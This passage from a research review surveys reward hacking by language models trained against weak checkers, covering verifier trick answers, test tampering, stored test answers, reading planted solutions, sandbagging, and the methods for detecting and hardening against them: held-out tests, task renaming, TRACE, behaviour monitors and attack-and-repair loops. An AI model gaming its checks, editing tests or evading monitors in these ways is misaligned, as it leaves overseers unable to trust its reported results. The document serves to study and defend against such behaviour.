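| Rules, then a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3% | No |
| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned as a verifier | 55.6% | From around iteration 450 |

Fine-tuning made the verifier better at judging a fixed set of answers. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But late in the student's training, the reward rose sharply while accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o with access to the correct answers, dropped steeply. As with step graders, how well the verifier judged ordinary answers was a poor guide to how well it would judge a student trained against it.

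A student does not find every error in its verifier, even after repeated grading. When Huang and colleagues tested the verifiers directly, the version without fine-tuning accepted an answer of empty symbols 23.6% of the time, and the fine-tuned version 29.5%. Only the student trained with the fine-tuned version exploited such answers. The researchers suspect that their students were too weak to exploit the other verifier. Chance may also have contributed, since a student can be rewarded for symbols only if it happens to try them.

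Learned verifiers do not always fail under repeated grading either. xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, hardly ever accepted the trick answers. In a further run with a 3-billion-parameter version, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward GPT-4o would have given.

### What imitation puts within reach

Fixed data affects the outcome of repeated grading because it changes which answers the student tries. Khalifa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three small models on 2,000 solutions each, varying the share of cheats. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on the same flawed tests.

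With 5% cheats in the data, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a cheating rate of about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20% cheats, both reached roughly 45 to 52%. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in every case, though it took longer with fewer cheats. The total amount of data was the same throughout, so the share of cheats explains the differences.

Imitation can also make it possible to train a model to work honestly. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) compared training a student to imitate a weak model with training it on rewards from one, using tasks in mathematics, science and competitive programming. Imitation alone did not bring out the student's full ability when the supervisor was much weaker. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led to reward hacking, but imitation followed by reinforcement learning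 worked reliably.

Weaker models supplied the supervision in both cases, so the kind of supervision was roughly constant, but the failures still differed. That favours the objection that how developers apply a checker matters more than the kind of checker. However, Ryd and colleagues had deliberately trained their student to underperform. It may have produced unusually few good answers for reinforcement learning to reward, so an ordinary student might game its supervisor less often.

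*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a related effect in Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been trained to underperform. The model learned little from reinforcement learning when the rewards were noisy, when there were few problems, or when the majority answer was used in place of the correct one. Substantial gains required fine-tuning on worked reasoning, not just on final answers. The largest gains also required further pretraining on relevant text.

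In some cases, repeated grading repairs damage done by imitation. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. A counterexample must satisfy the statement's conditions but violate its conclusion, and a program checked both. After fine-tuning, 31% of the model's answers satisfied the conditions without violating the conclusion, up from 1%. The model had learned what a counterexample looks like without reliably producing one, and it never declined to answer. (Part of the rise came from formatting, because 55% of its earlier answers lacked the required tags.)

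Reinforcement learning with the program's verdicts made the model somewhat more cautious again. When only a complete counterexample was rewarded, the model declined to answer 10% of the time. When partial success was also rewarded, it declined only 2% of the time and made more partly correct attempts. The success rate was about 50% under both rewards. The tool had few errors to exploit here, so applying it repeatedly helped.

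### Whether a tool's errors are easier to find

The original argument makes only one claim about the kind of checker, that a tool's errors are narrow, repeatable and open to inspection. Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a strong 32-billion-parameter model, and their results support this claim fairly well. When one of these checkers accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time.

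Nearly all of the errors were false rejects, such as failing "180 minutes" when the reference answer was "3 hours". The checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and more when the problems were harder or the answers came from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers. A tool can therefore become less accurate as the models it checks improve, even if it almost never accepts wrong answers.

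These false rejects seem to have done lasting harm. The student trained with rules alone finished 2.3 points behind the one whose checker re-examined rejected answers, and more training did not close the gap. In the arithmetic experiments, however, students largely recovered from false rejects by changing the format of their answers. That may be harder when an answer has many equivalent forms and the student cannot tell which one the rules accept.

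When verdicts are repeatable, a developer can reproduce a faulty one and trace its cause, but a student model can also receive the same undeserved reward every time. Repeatability does not clearly distinguish tools from learned graders, because a learned grader that outputs a score directly also gives the same score whenever it receives the same text.

A tool's errors can also be broad. A symbol that the trained verifier accepts could earn a reward on many different mathematics problems. Similarly, the edit that disabled the tests in Countdown-Code worked on every puzzle.

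Inspection works best for small tools. Anyone who reads the three tests for duplicates can notice that repeated numbers are always next to each other. For larger projects, Rajan needed a capable model and several rounds of attempts to reveal some of the gaps, and Zhang kept finding faults even in the extra tests for short Python exercises. People can at least read the rules and tests, whereas a learned grader's parameters contain no comparable list of what it will accept.

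Developers can still discover a learned grader's weaknesses by experiment. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of trick answer on 471 problems and found many that worked, including the two that their student had discovered. Larger judges usually did better, but not always. Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 12.0% of the trick answers on average, compared with 1.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, a general model of the same size. Such a search cannot show that a grader has no other weaknesses.

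### Small models that write tests for larger ones

A test written by a weak model doesn't fit neatly into either column of the table. The computer runs the test exactly, but the expected output is the weak model's answer, so it is a kind of label. A model that misinterpreted the duplicates task might write a test whose expected output for [4, 7, 4] is the same list unchanged. That test would pass the neighbour-comparing program and fail a correct one.

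Such tests can still help stronger models. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CodeRM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write tests. For each problem, another model wrote 100 programs and CodeRM wrote 100 tests, and the program that passed the most tests became the final answer. They compared this method with choosing a program at random and with an 8-billion-parameter learned grader. HumanEval Plus and MBPP Plus are the benchmarks with EvalPlus's extra tests.

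| How the program is chosen | Llama3-70B, HumanEval Plus | GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval Plus | Llama3-70B, MBPP Plus | GPT-4o-mini, MBPP Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 73.7% | 83.0% | 69.3% | 71.6% |
| By the learned grader | 75.0% | 83.5% | 70.6% | 69.0% |
| By CodeRM's tests | 78.7% | 86.4% | 72.4% | 75.2% |

CodeRM's tests beat the learned grader in all four comparisons, but the results reflect differences in training as well as the difference between a tool and a learned grader. CodeRM was trained specifically to write tests for code. Its training examples came from Llama-3.1-70B, and the researchers kept only tests that a known correct solution passed, so some of its skill came from a stronger model and from correct solutions. The learned grader was a general model that scores answers on several objectives.

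The individual tests were quite unreliable. Ma and colleagues measured their error rates on programs written by Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test writer | Number of tests | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 13.7% | 46.1% |
| CodeRM-8B | 1 | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| CodeRM-8B | 100 | 16.5% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1 | 11.1% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 17.2% | 26.0% |

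Combining CodeRM's tests greatly reduced false rejects but raised false accepts somewhat, as one might expect when a program can fail some tests and still win the vote. Correct programs passed more often than wrong ones, by 50 percentage points with one test and 61 with a hundred. CodeRM did slightly worse than the 70-billion-parameter model with one test but better with a hundred. Ma and colleagues suggest that its tests were more varied, so their errors overlapped less.

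If the errors were random, a gap this large would be more than enough for reinforcement learning to move a student towards correct programs. But a test writer probably makes the same mistakes on the same problems each time, so many of its errors are unlikely to be random. The test writer also sees a candidate program with the problem, so a bug in the program could influence the expected outputs. In one set-up, performance fell as the number of candidate programs grew. The researchers compare this with earlier cases in which wrong solutions misled a checker.

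Ma and colleagues used the tests only to select programs, so their results do not show whether a student would learn to exploit a small model's tests. The risk is clearest when the student and the test writer are the same model. In one *MONA* (2025) experiment, an agent wrote tests for a problem and then a program to solve it. Most of its reward came from the share of its own tests that the program passed. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to exploit this across the two steps. Running the tests exactly did not prevent this, because the agent had influenced what they checked.

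### An experiment that would separate the two comparisons

No published experiment appears to have trained the same student under all four combinations. Huang and colleagues compared rules with learned verifiers under repeated grading, but they used fixed answers only to measure the verifiers' accuracy. Khalifa and colleagues applied one tool in both ways, and Ryd and colleagues did much the same with supervision from weak models. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) comes close, with models trained on both verifiable and non-verifiable tasks, using data that was either fixed in advance or refreshed during training. Performance was much better with fresh data, but the paper's conclusions do not cover gaming.

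A suitable experiment could use one student model and one set of programming tasks, with thorough held-out tests to measure the true score. The tool would be a short test suite, and the learned grader would be a small model trained on labelled programs. The researchers would adjust the grader until its false-positive and false-negative rates on the untrained student's programs matched those of the short test suite. Each checker would then select programs once from the untrained student's work for fine-tuning and, in a separate run, supply the reward for reinforcement learning. All four trained copies of the student would write programs, because students in the weak-to-strong language tasks only chose between two answers and so could not produce new kinds of wrong work.

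If gaming depends only on repeated grading, it should grow in both reinforcement learning runs and stay rare after fine-tuning. If it also depends on the kind of checker, the two reinforcement learning runs should show different amounts of gaming, even though their checkers started with equal error rates.

Until someone runs such an experiment, those who think tools fail differently can argue that tools are easier to inspect. When a wrong program passes, a developer can usually trace it to a missing or faulty test, which makes repair easier. They can also point out that Huang and colleagues' student gamed a learned verifier but not the rules. Their opponents can reply that the rules accepted almost no wrong answers to begin with, so the result may reflect how many errors there were more than what kind, and that students gamed the tests in Countdown-Code as badly as students have gamed any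 learned grader. On gaming, the opponents have the stronger case, because the clearest difference so far is between two ways of applying the same tool to the same students.

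## Telling gaming from learning when the checker is weaker than the student

A student's proxy score rises whether the student learns the task or learns to game the checker. Arunkumar and colleagues could tell the two apart because their task had an exact true score. A supervisor with only a weak checker has no such score and may have no better judge to ask.

Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone cannot show whether a student is gaming its checker or learning the task. Suppose a prompt asks for a program that removes the repeats from a list, and the student's pass rate climbs from 20% to 90% as it learns to compare neighbouring items. Its programs are wrong if the supervisor wants every repeat removed, but correct if the supervisor only wants runs of equal neighbours shortened. The record of prompts, programs and verdicts is identical in both cases, so no monitor that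 works from the record can tell them apart. More detailed logs don't help, because the proof already allows the monitor to see every probability and gradient.

To do better, a monitor must add to the record either outside evidence or an assumption about what gaming looks like. The methods below differ mainly in what they add.

### Held-out tests, model judges and edited files

*EvilGenie* compared three detection methods on 154 hard puzzles from LiveCodeBench. The researchers set aside 30% of each puzzle's tests, up to a maximum of ten, and left the rest in a folder where the agent could read and edit them. Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI attempted the puzzles, and people reviewed the submissions that any method flagged.

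Held-out tests flag a program that passes every visible test but fails a hidden one, which happened in 14 of the 462 submissions. Seven were gaming, three used a rule of thumb that does not solve the puzzle in general, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. A lower held-out score is therefore weak evidence of gaming by itself, as Khalifa and colleagues also point out. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data. The drop was larger in runs that a judge model labelled as gaming, but the judge's input included the held-out scores, so the two measures were not independent.

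The hidden tests also missed some bad work. Three of Claude's rule-of-thumb programs passed them because the hidden tests came from the full suites, which had gaps. At least two programs in which Claude had stored test answers failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible and hidden results could not have flagged them.

Model judges, which read the puzzle and the final program but not the tests, did better. On the 145 puzzles with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors on the submissions from Codex and Claude Code, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Recognising stored answers seems to take less ability than solving the puzzle, which is encouraging for a supervisor weaker than the student. The researchers concluded that held-out tests improved detection only minimally.

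However, only 12 of the 308 submissions in this comparison were gaming, and reviewers did not systematically check unflagged submissions, so a trick that escaped all the methods would not count as an error. The judges were also less reliable on the nine puzzles with faulty or overly narrow tests. One puzzle had a wrong expected output, and a judge that could not see the tests could not detect that a program's odd behaviour matched it. *EvilGenie* also cites results from METR's more complex tasks, where a GPT-5 judge missed about one in six cases of gaming and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the rest.

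Hidden tests revealed more in SpecBench than in *EvilGenie*. SpecBench had larger programs, and Zhao and colleagues used hidden tests of a different kind from the visible ones, while *EvilGenie* chose its hidden tests at random from the same suite as the visible ones. Hidden tests probably add most when they check something the visible tests don't, but then someone has to write a better checker and keep it out of training.

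Edit detection needs the least information, only a record of changes to the test files. It misses programs that store answers without changing those files, and it can flag correct programs. Gemini was the only agent that changed or deleted test files, usually to clean up after passing, and its programs in those cases were correct. Whether these cases count as gaming depends on the definition. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any forbidden edit as gaming, even if the answer is right, because its instructions prohibited the edit itself.

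### Restating the task

A student that has learned a task should still succeed if the names in it change. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used this to detect gaming in logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound, and the student must write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker only checks that the rule labels the puzzle's trains correctly, so a student can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

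To catch this, the researchers rename every train and car, keep the colours and other properties, and run the same rule again. A general rule still works, but a list of the old names fails. The method needs only a change that should make no difference to a correct solution, so it works without a reference answer or a stronger model. The same idea is behind rephrasing an answer before a step grader scores it.

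The duplicates task allows a similar change. If we add 10 to every number in the test inputs and outputs, a correct program should still pass. The table compares this change with a new held-out test on [4, 7, 4] that accepts the answer in either order.

| Program | Three original tests | Same tests plus 10 | New test on [4, 7, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first copy of every number (correct) | pass | pass | pass |
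| Stores the three expected outputs | pass | **fail** | fail |
| Returns the first and last numbers | pass | pass | fail |
| Compares neighbours | pass | pass | fail |
| Deletes copies while looping | pass | pass | pass |

The restated tests catch only the program with stored answers. They miss the two honest mistakes and the first-and-last program, which does not depend on the particular numbers. The held-out test catches more wrong programs but cannot distinguish the honest mistake from the gaming.

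On 1,000 puzzles, Helff and colleagues found 368 shortcuts from GPT-5 nano, 83 from GPT-5 mini at high reasoning effort and four from GPT-5, mostly on the harder puzzles. GPT-5 mini produced none at low effort and 32 at medium. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models produced none. The researchers conclude that the behaviour is specific to reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning on automatic verdicts, and that it increases with reasoning effort.

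Their larger results page, *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, weakens both conclusions. Many newer reasoning models have no detected shortcuts, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2.5. GPT-5 nano produced fewer shortcuts at high effort than at medium (325 against 368), and the count for the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B fell from 57 to 11. Training of this kind can lead to shortcuts but often doesn't.

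A training experiment gives better evidence of the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original checker and the other with the renamed version. In the first run, the scores from the two checkers rose together until around step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment used one model and one family of puzzles, whose objects are unusually easy to rename.

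### How early the student can pass

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that gaming the checker is easier than solving the task, so a student that games it may write a long, plausible chain of reasoning that it did not need. The paper's method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the student answer immediately, and records how often the checker passes the answer.

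Suppose two students both pass with their full reasoning:

| Share of reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student solving the problem | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| Student gaming the checker | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |

The TRACE score is the area under the curve of pass rate against the amount of reasoning kept, which the average pass rate approximates. Wang and colleagues flag an answer if its score is higher than the same student's average score before reinforcement learning.

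The tests used Qwen2.5 students that had learned to exploit deliberate loopholes. In one mathematics set-up, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number, and students learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. A 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning had trouble detecting the use of either loophole, because the reasoning looked normal.

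The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 when a method flags every case of gaming and nothing else. For a 3-billion-parameter student that had trained with leaked answers, TRACE scored close to 1.0 in mathematics, and the monitor scored about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored less than 0.1. Across the mathematics experiments, TRACE improved on the larger monitor by more than 65%.

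TRACE does not need a model stronger than the student, because it uses the weak checker's verdicts, flaws included. This could matter more as students improve, because gaming was harder for the monitors to detect in stronger students, and increasing the monitor from 14 to 72 billion parameters did not help much. But the students were much smaller than the largest monitor, so the experiments did not test a student stronger than every available judge.

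TRACE can also help locate a loophole. Wang and colleagues sorted a student's answers into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups. The model identified the disguised answers as the loophole. When they sorted the answers by the monitor's verdicts instead, it did not.

The assumption behind TRACE also limits where it works. TRACE would probably miss the mistake if a student wrote the neighbour-comparing program in good faith, because that may take as much reasoning as writing a correct program. It cannot score a student that writes no reasoning, which happened with a 1.5-billion-parameter model in one programming set-up. A student that keeps reasoning after it has found the answer could cause false alarms, and a student that was already gaming before training would raise the threshold. Wang and colleagues also expect penalising high scores during training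 to teach the student to game the checker in ways that only work with the full reasoning, though they didn't test this.

### Shortcuts that report their own use

A supervisor can also plant a shortcut and log whether the student takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* adds shortcuts to text games. These include a hidden file with the solution, a bug in the game's code and a file with the opponent's instructions. Software records any use of them, so nobody has to interpret the student's behaviour.

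Across 21 games, 12 models took a planted shortcut in 17.2% of runs on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Most models did so more often as the games got harder. A model's use of one kind of shortcut poorly predicted its use of another. GPT-5.4 mini never opened hidden solutions but exploited bugs in 40% of runs, while GLM-5.1 opened hidden solutions in 10% of runs and read its opponent's instructions in 60%.

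*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 practical coding tasks. It put each task's solution and tests in a folder with a note saying the files were for validating the benchmark. The table shows how often two agents opened the solution or tests under different instructions.

| Extra instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
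| Avoid any vulnerability that allows an unintended solution | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read this folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The researchers consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a supervisor can't name a weakness that nobody has found yet.

A logged access certainly happened, but it is not always clear whether it was gaming. On one task without extra instructions, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the full reference solution and matched its behaviour, then told the user what it had done and offered to redo the work without the file. The log also misses any trick the designers did not plant, so Roth and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound.

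They also ran four of the models on two other benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The models gamed 78 to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench and at most 2% in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 took the planted shortcuts more often than the other three but gamed ImpossibleBench the least. A low rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

### When a good checker appears to fail

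*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that honest learning can lower a checker's accuracy, so a supervisor who takes a drop in accuracy as a sign of gaming may be wrong. The problem arises when success requires two conditions, a separate checker scores one of them, and the supervisor judges that checker by how well it predicts overall success.

In one example, an answer to a grade-school word problem from GSM8K succeeds only if it is correct and appears in a box. One checker scores only the format. A common measure of a checker's quality is AUC, the chance that the checker scores a random successful answer above a random failed one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

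Some failed answers have the wrong format, and a good format checker ranks these below the successful ones. Others have the right format but the wrong number, and here the checker can only guess, because both answers satisfy the condition it scores. If *q* is the share of failed answers that have the right format:

measured AUC = (1 − *q*) × AUC against wrongly formatted answers + *q* × AUC against the other failures

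As the student masters the format, *q* rises and the measure depends more on comparisons that the checker was never meant to judge. Cieślak and Łubiński measured the following before and after training a Qwen2.5 student:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Student's answers that fully succeed | 30% | 65% |
| Student's answers with the right format | 42% | 98% |
| Failed answers with the right format (*q*) | 16% | 96% |
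| AUC against wrongly formatted answers | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| AUC against the other failures | 0.507 | 0.489 |
| Measured AUC | 0.919 | 0.506 |

Before training, the formula gives 0.84 × 0.997 + 0.16 × 0.507, or about 0.92. Afterwards it gives 0.04 × 0.995 + 0.96 × 0.489, or about 0.51. The checker still recognises bad formatting as well as before, but its overall score now looks like the result of guessing. Even a perfect format checker would have dropped from 0.922 to 0.519 on the same answers.

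Real gaming can also lower the checker's AUC. In an engine-design task, a generator exploited a checker, which predicted a feasibility of 0.9999 when only 1.8% of the generator's designs were feasible. The supervisor therefore cannot tell from the drop in AUC whether the student has learned the condition or learned to fake it. With *q* at 96% and a measured AUC of 0.506, the checker's true AUC against wrongly formatted answers could be anything from 0 to 1.

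The measure can also rank the worse of two checkers higher. Suppose checker A has an AUC of 1 against wrongly formatted answers and 0.5 against the other failures, while checker B has 0.9 and 0.6 because it picks up some hints about whether the number is right. Once *q* passes 50%, B gets the higher measured AUC, although A is better at checking format. This happened in the engine task, where an exact feasibility check scored 0.515 and an imperfect learned one scored 0.532. It did not happen on GSM8K because the format checker there had picked up no useful hints.

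### The harm from retraining on that evidence

A supervisor who sees the AUC fall may retrain the checker on the student's latest answers. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with heart-signal processing programs that had to stay within time and memory limits. The original checkers recognised violations perfectly, with an AUC of 1. A rule to retrain whenever the measured AUC fell by at least 0.05 would have triggered retraining in all four set-ups.

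Retraining on overall success made the checkers worse at recognising violations. On programs the student wrote before its further training, AUC fell by 0.09 to 0.12 for the small neural network checkers and by 0.43 to 0.48 for the decision-tree checkers. When a retrained checker helped to pick the best of 16 programs, violations rose by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points. Retraining also did not reliably raise the measured AUC that had prompted it.

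Labels for the right condition did not always prevent a drop in AUC. The improved student rarely broke the limits, so its programs contained few violations to learn from, and one decision-tree checker still lost 0.235. Adding an equal number of programs from the earlier student, including ones that broke the limits, kept the AUC at 1 in every set-up.

The repair is to keep old failures and test each checker against failures of its own condition. Labelling the current student's failed answers at random is inefficient, since at a *q* of 96% only about four in 100 would have the wrong format. With stored failures, a supervisor can build two test sets with different known values of *q* and solve for the two unknown AUCs. If the measured AUC is 0.9 when *q* is 20% and 0.6 when *q* is 80%:

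0.8*a* + 0.2*c* = 0.9

0.2*a* + 0.8*c* = 0.6

The solution is *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, so the checker is perfect on its own condition and performs at chance on the rest. This works only if someone knows which condition each stored answer failed and the checker behaves the same way on both sets.

The retraining experiment used small classifiers and one signal-processing benchmark, so the size of the damage may differ for language-model graders. The formula holds for any checker that scores one of two conditions. Graders that judge a rubric criterion by criterion could have the same problem, although Cieślak and Łubiński do not claim that any developer retrains them this way.

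### Learning from the weak checker alone

A supervisor without a better judge can still run the weak checker on restated tasks or shortened reasoning, and can log what the student opens or edits. None of this requires correct answers. The self-internalization gap can also help show when progress has stopped. All of these methods can miss an honest mistake, such as comparing neighbours.

A supervisor needs some correct verdicts to find such mistakes, but perhaps not many. If 20% of passing answers are wrong, a random sample of 14 has about a 96% chance of including at least one wrong answer. A supervisor may be able to examine 14 answers thoroughly even when checking millions is impossible. Auditing the test suite before training can also show which tasks need the most attention.

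Ordinary GRPO left only 2.2% of answers correct in the digit-replacement task. Moya and colleagues then obtained correct labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers and used them to steer training away from the errors, which raised the share of correct answers to test prompts to 95.2%. Those labels were exact, but a supervisor who overlooks an error when writing the tests may overlook it again in an audit.

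## Repairing and strengthening a weak checker

A supervisor who finds a student gaming its checker can repair the checker and carry on training. The team that develops the Qwen models argues in *The Verification Horizon* that such repairs can never stop, because "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". The argument has three premises:

- A checker only approximates what people want, and people cannot spell out everything they want in advance.
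- Training a student against an approximation widens the gap between the two.
- A student that keeps improving will either exploit the gap or pass every task, and the reward then stops guiding it.

### Whether every fixed reward wears out

Most checkers only approximate what people want, but a few are exact. The Qwen team cites Rice's theorem, by which no single algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. Checking programs for one task is much easier. For example, twelve tests are enough to show whether a program gives the right number of days for each month. Arunkumar and colleagues also had an exact score for their access-policy explanations, and training on it improved the student model in both main runs.

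Training does not always widen the gap. Zhang's small student models trained on weak tests for up to 800 steps with no measurable rise in false accepts. With the strong rubric grader that Mahmoud and colleagues used, the student's HealthBench score held through the end of training. But these runs were short, and in the Qwen team's experiments, one student's true performance dropped sharply late in training.

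Passing every task is a separate problem that calls for harder tasks, because a student that did so would stop learning even with a perfect checker. The rest of the argument depends on better students gaming the checker more, and the evidence for that is mixed. The Qwen team's claim is therefore a reasonable forecast for long runs on open-ended tasks, but not a general rule.

Repair also requires information that the checker's verdicts do not contain. Moya and colleagues proved that no correction based on the training record alone can guarantee fewer wrong passes without also reducing correct ones. The same record can fit two different tasks, so a correction that removes errors under one may remove correct answers under the other. A penalty for drifting from a reference model has the same limitation.

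### Filtering tasks and monitoring behaviour

The Qwen team first tried removing tasks with unreliable tests. One task's instructions were in a private chat channel that the student could not open, and another task's test required a misspelling in the output. To find such tasks, a judge model explored each project, ran commands and decided whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. When it could also see the reference fix, its F1 score against human labels was 0.91 for clarity and 0.81 for whether the tests matched the instructions.

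Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified. In the SWE-Gym experiments, removing or repairing unfair tasks also helped, while adding stricter tests barely changed held-out scores. The filter needs a judge that understands the task, and the judge is more reliable when it has the reference fix. A supervisor may have neither such a judge nor a reference fix for work beyond its own ability.

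The team's second measure was a behaviour monitor. Tests check only the finished code, so they can't show whether a student wrote a fix or found it online. Students retrieved a ready-made solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72.3% of those attempts passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. When students tampered with the tests' expected results, only 47.3% of attempts passed. The team had already closed some obvious routes, and students may also have tampered mostly when they were stuck.

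The monitor compares a log of the student's commands, network access and file edits with a list of suspicious patterns. If it finds a match, the student receives a penalty during training. A reviewing agent periodically reads recent attempts, especially those that passed or triggered the monitor, and adds any new, recurring shortcuts to the list. The table averages the results over three versions of SWE-bench.

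| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and not flagged ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed but flagged ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The paper's introduction credits the filter and the monitor together, but this comparison changed only the monitor.

The same monitor penalised the student and classified its solutions as hacked or clean, so shortcuts the monitor did not detect would count as clean. The reviewing agent makes this less likely, but showing how much of the 20-point rise in clean solutions came from solutions without shortcuts would require a separate judge. The monitor may also have flagged some correct solutions.

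For web pages, the team changed what the checker looked at. Judges that read the code and a few screenshots led student models to write longer and longer code. With a judge that operated the page in a browser, test results were better and code length stayed stable.

Better instructions for a judge helped only up to a point. In one study, a model asked to evaluate entire software projects sometimes repaired the code before grading it or made excuses for failures. Over four versions of the instructions, its rate of picking the best candidate rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a fifth version with even more detailed rules lowered it to 59.6%. The study proposes updating the evaluator as the student improves, but did not test this.

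### A weaker model that attacks and repairs the checker

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a weaker model can repair a checker to resist cheating by stronger ones. The main experiment used 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of practical jobs that an agent does by typing commands. GPT-5.6 Luna repaired the checkers, and then three stronger models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) tried to cheat them.

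The procedure starts by separating grading from the agent's workspace. Software runs a reference solution, notes which files it changes, and uses them to draw up a list of outputs. Only those outputs go into a fresh environment that holds the checker, so the agent cannot edit the checker directly. Up to 15 rounds of attack and repair follow:

1. An attacker has three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. It can read the checker.
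2. A judge decides whether a rewarded attempt cheated or really completed the task.
3. If it cheated, a fixer proposes a change to the checker, the list of outputs or the agent's environment.
4. The change must pass three safeguards. A reviewer rejects it if it weakens the checks or alters the task, all stored legitimate solutions must still pass, and a solver that sees only the original instructions must complete the task.
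5. If the change fails, the fixer learns why and tries again. If it succeeds, the attacker moves on to the repaired checker.

The fresh solver can catch mistakes that the stored solutions miss. In one task, the agent had to write a program that classifies images. All 11 stored solutions passed after a repair, but the solver's program needed a file that the fixer had left off the list of outputs. The fixer added it to the list, and both the stored and new solutions then passed.

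The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, which made three attempts at each task under each condition. The last three columns show how often it cheated successfully.

| Checker | Honest attempts that passed | No hints | Hints from published exploits | Able to read the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| After separation | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
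| After all repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The researchers told Opus 5 to cheat in all three conditions, so these figures measure how often it could cheat, not how often it would choose to.

Separation stopped most attacks when the model could not see the checker, but very few when it could. The repairs helped in both cases, though later rounds helped less. When Opus 5 could read the checker, its attacks succeeded 76.8% of the time after two rounds of repairs, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. After fifteen rounds, it still cheated at least once on 73 of the 102 tasks.

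A student usually cannot read its checker, so the 12.1% figure is more relevant. However, the student makes many more attempts than Opus 5 did and receives a verdict on each, so it might gradually learn what a model with access to the checker could see at once. Zeng and colleagues leave training against the repaired checkers to future work.

Removing parts of the procedure showed what made it work:

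| Version | Honest attempts that passed | Successful cheating by Opus 5 when able to read the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 91.2% | 63.1% |
| Attacker in the loop cannot read the checker | 93.8% | 91.2% |
| No separation | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| No safeguards | 71.2% | 57.5% |
| One repair after collecting up to 15 attacks | 93.8% | 83.3% |

The weaker model evidently made up for much of its disadvantage by reading the checker. The safeguards reduced protection by about six points but prevented the rejection of twenty points of honest work. That seems worthwhile for training, since false rejects appeared to do more harm than false accepts in the SWE-Gym experiments.

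The procedure also worked on two other task collections, though less completely on one. On 53 KernelBench tasks, which ask for faster programs for graphics chips, Opus 5's success rate without hints fell from 93.1% to zero. On 155 automatically generated SETA tasks, it fell from 90.1% to 35.1%. When Opus 5 could read the checker, it still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts on KernelBench and 74.2% on SETA. Repairs cost an estimated $1.45 to $4.42 per task, not counting some of the judging and reviewing.

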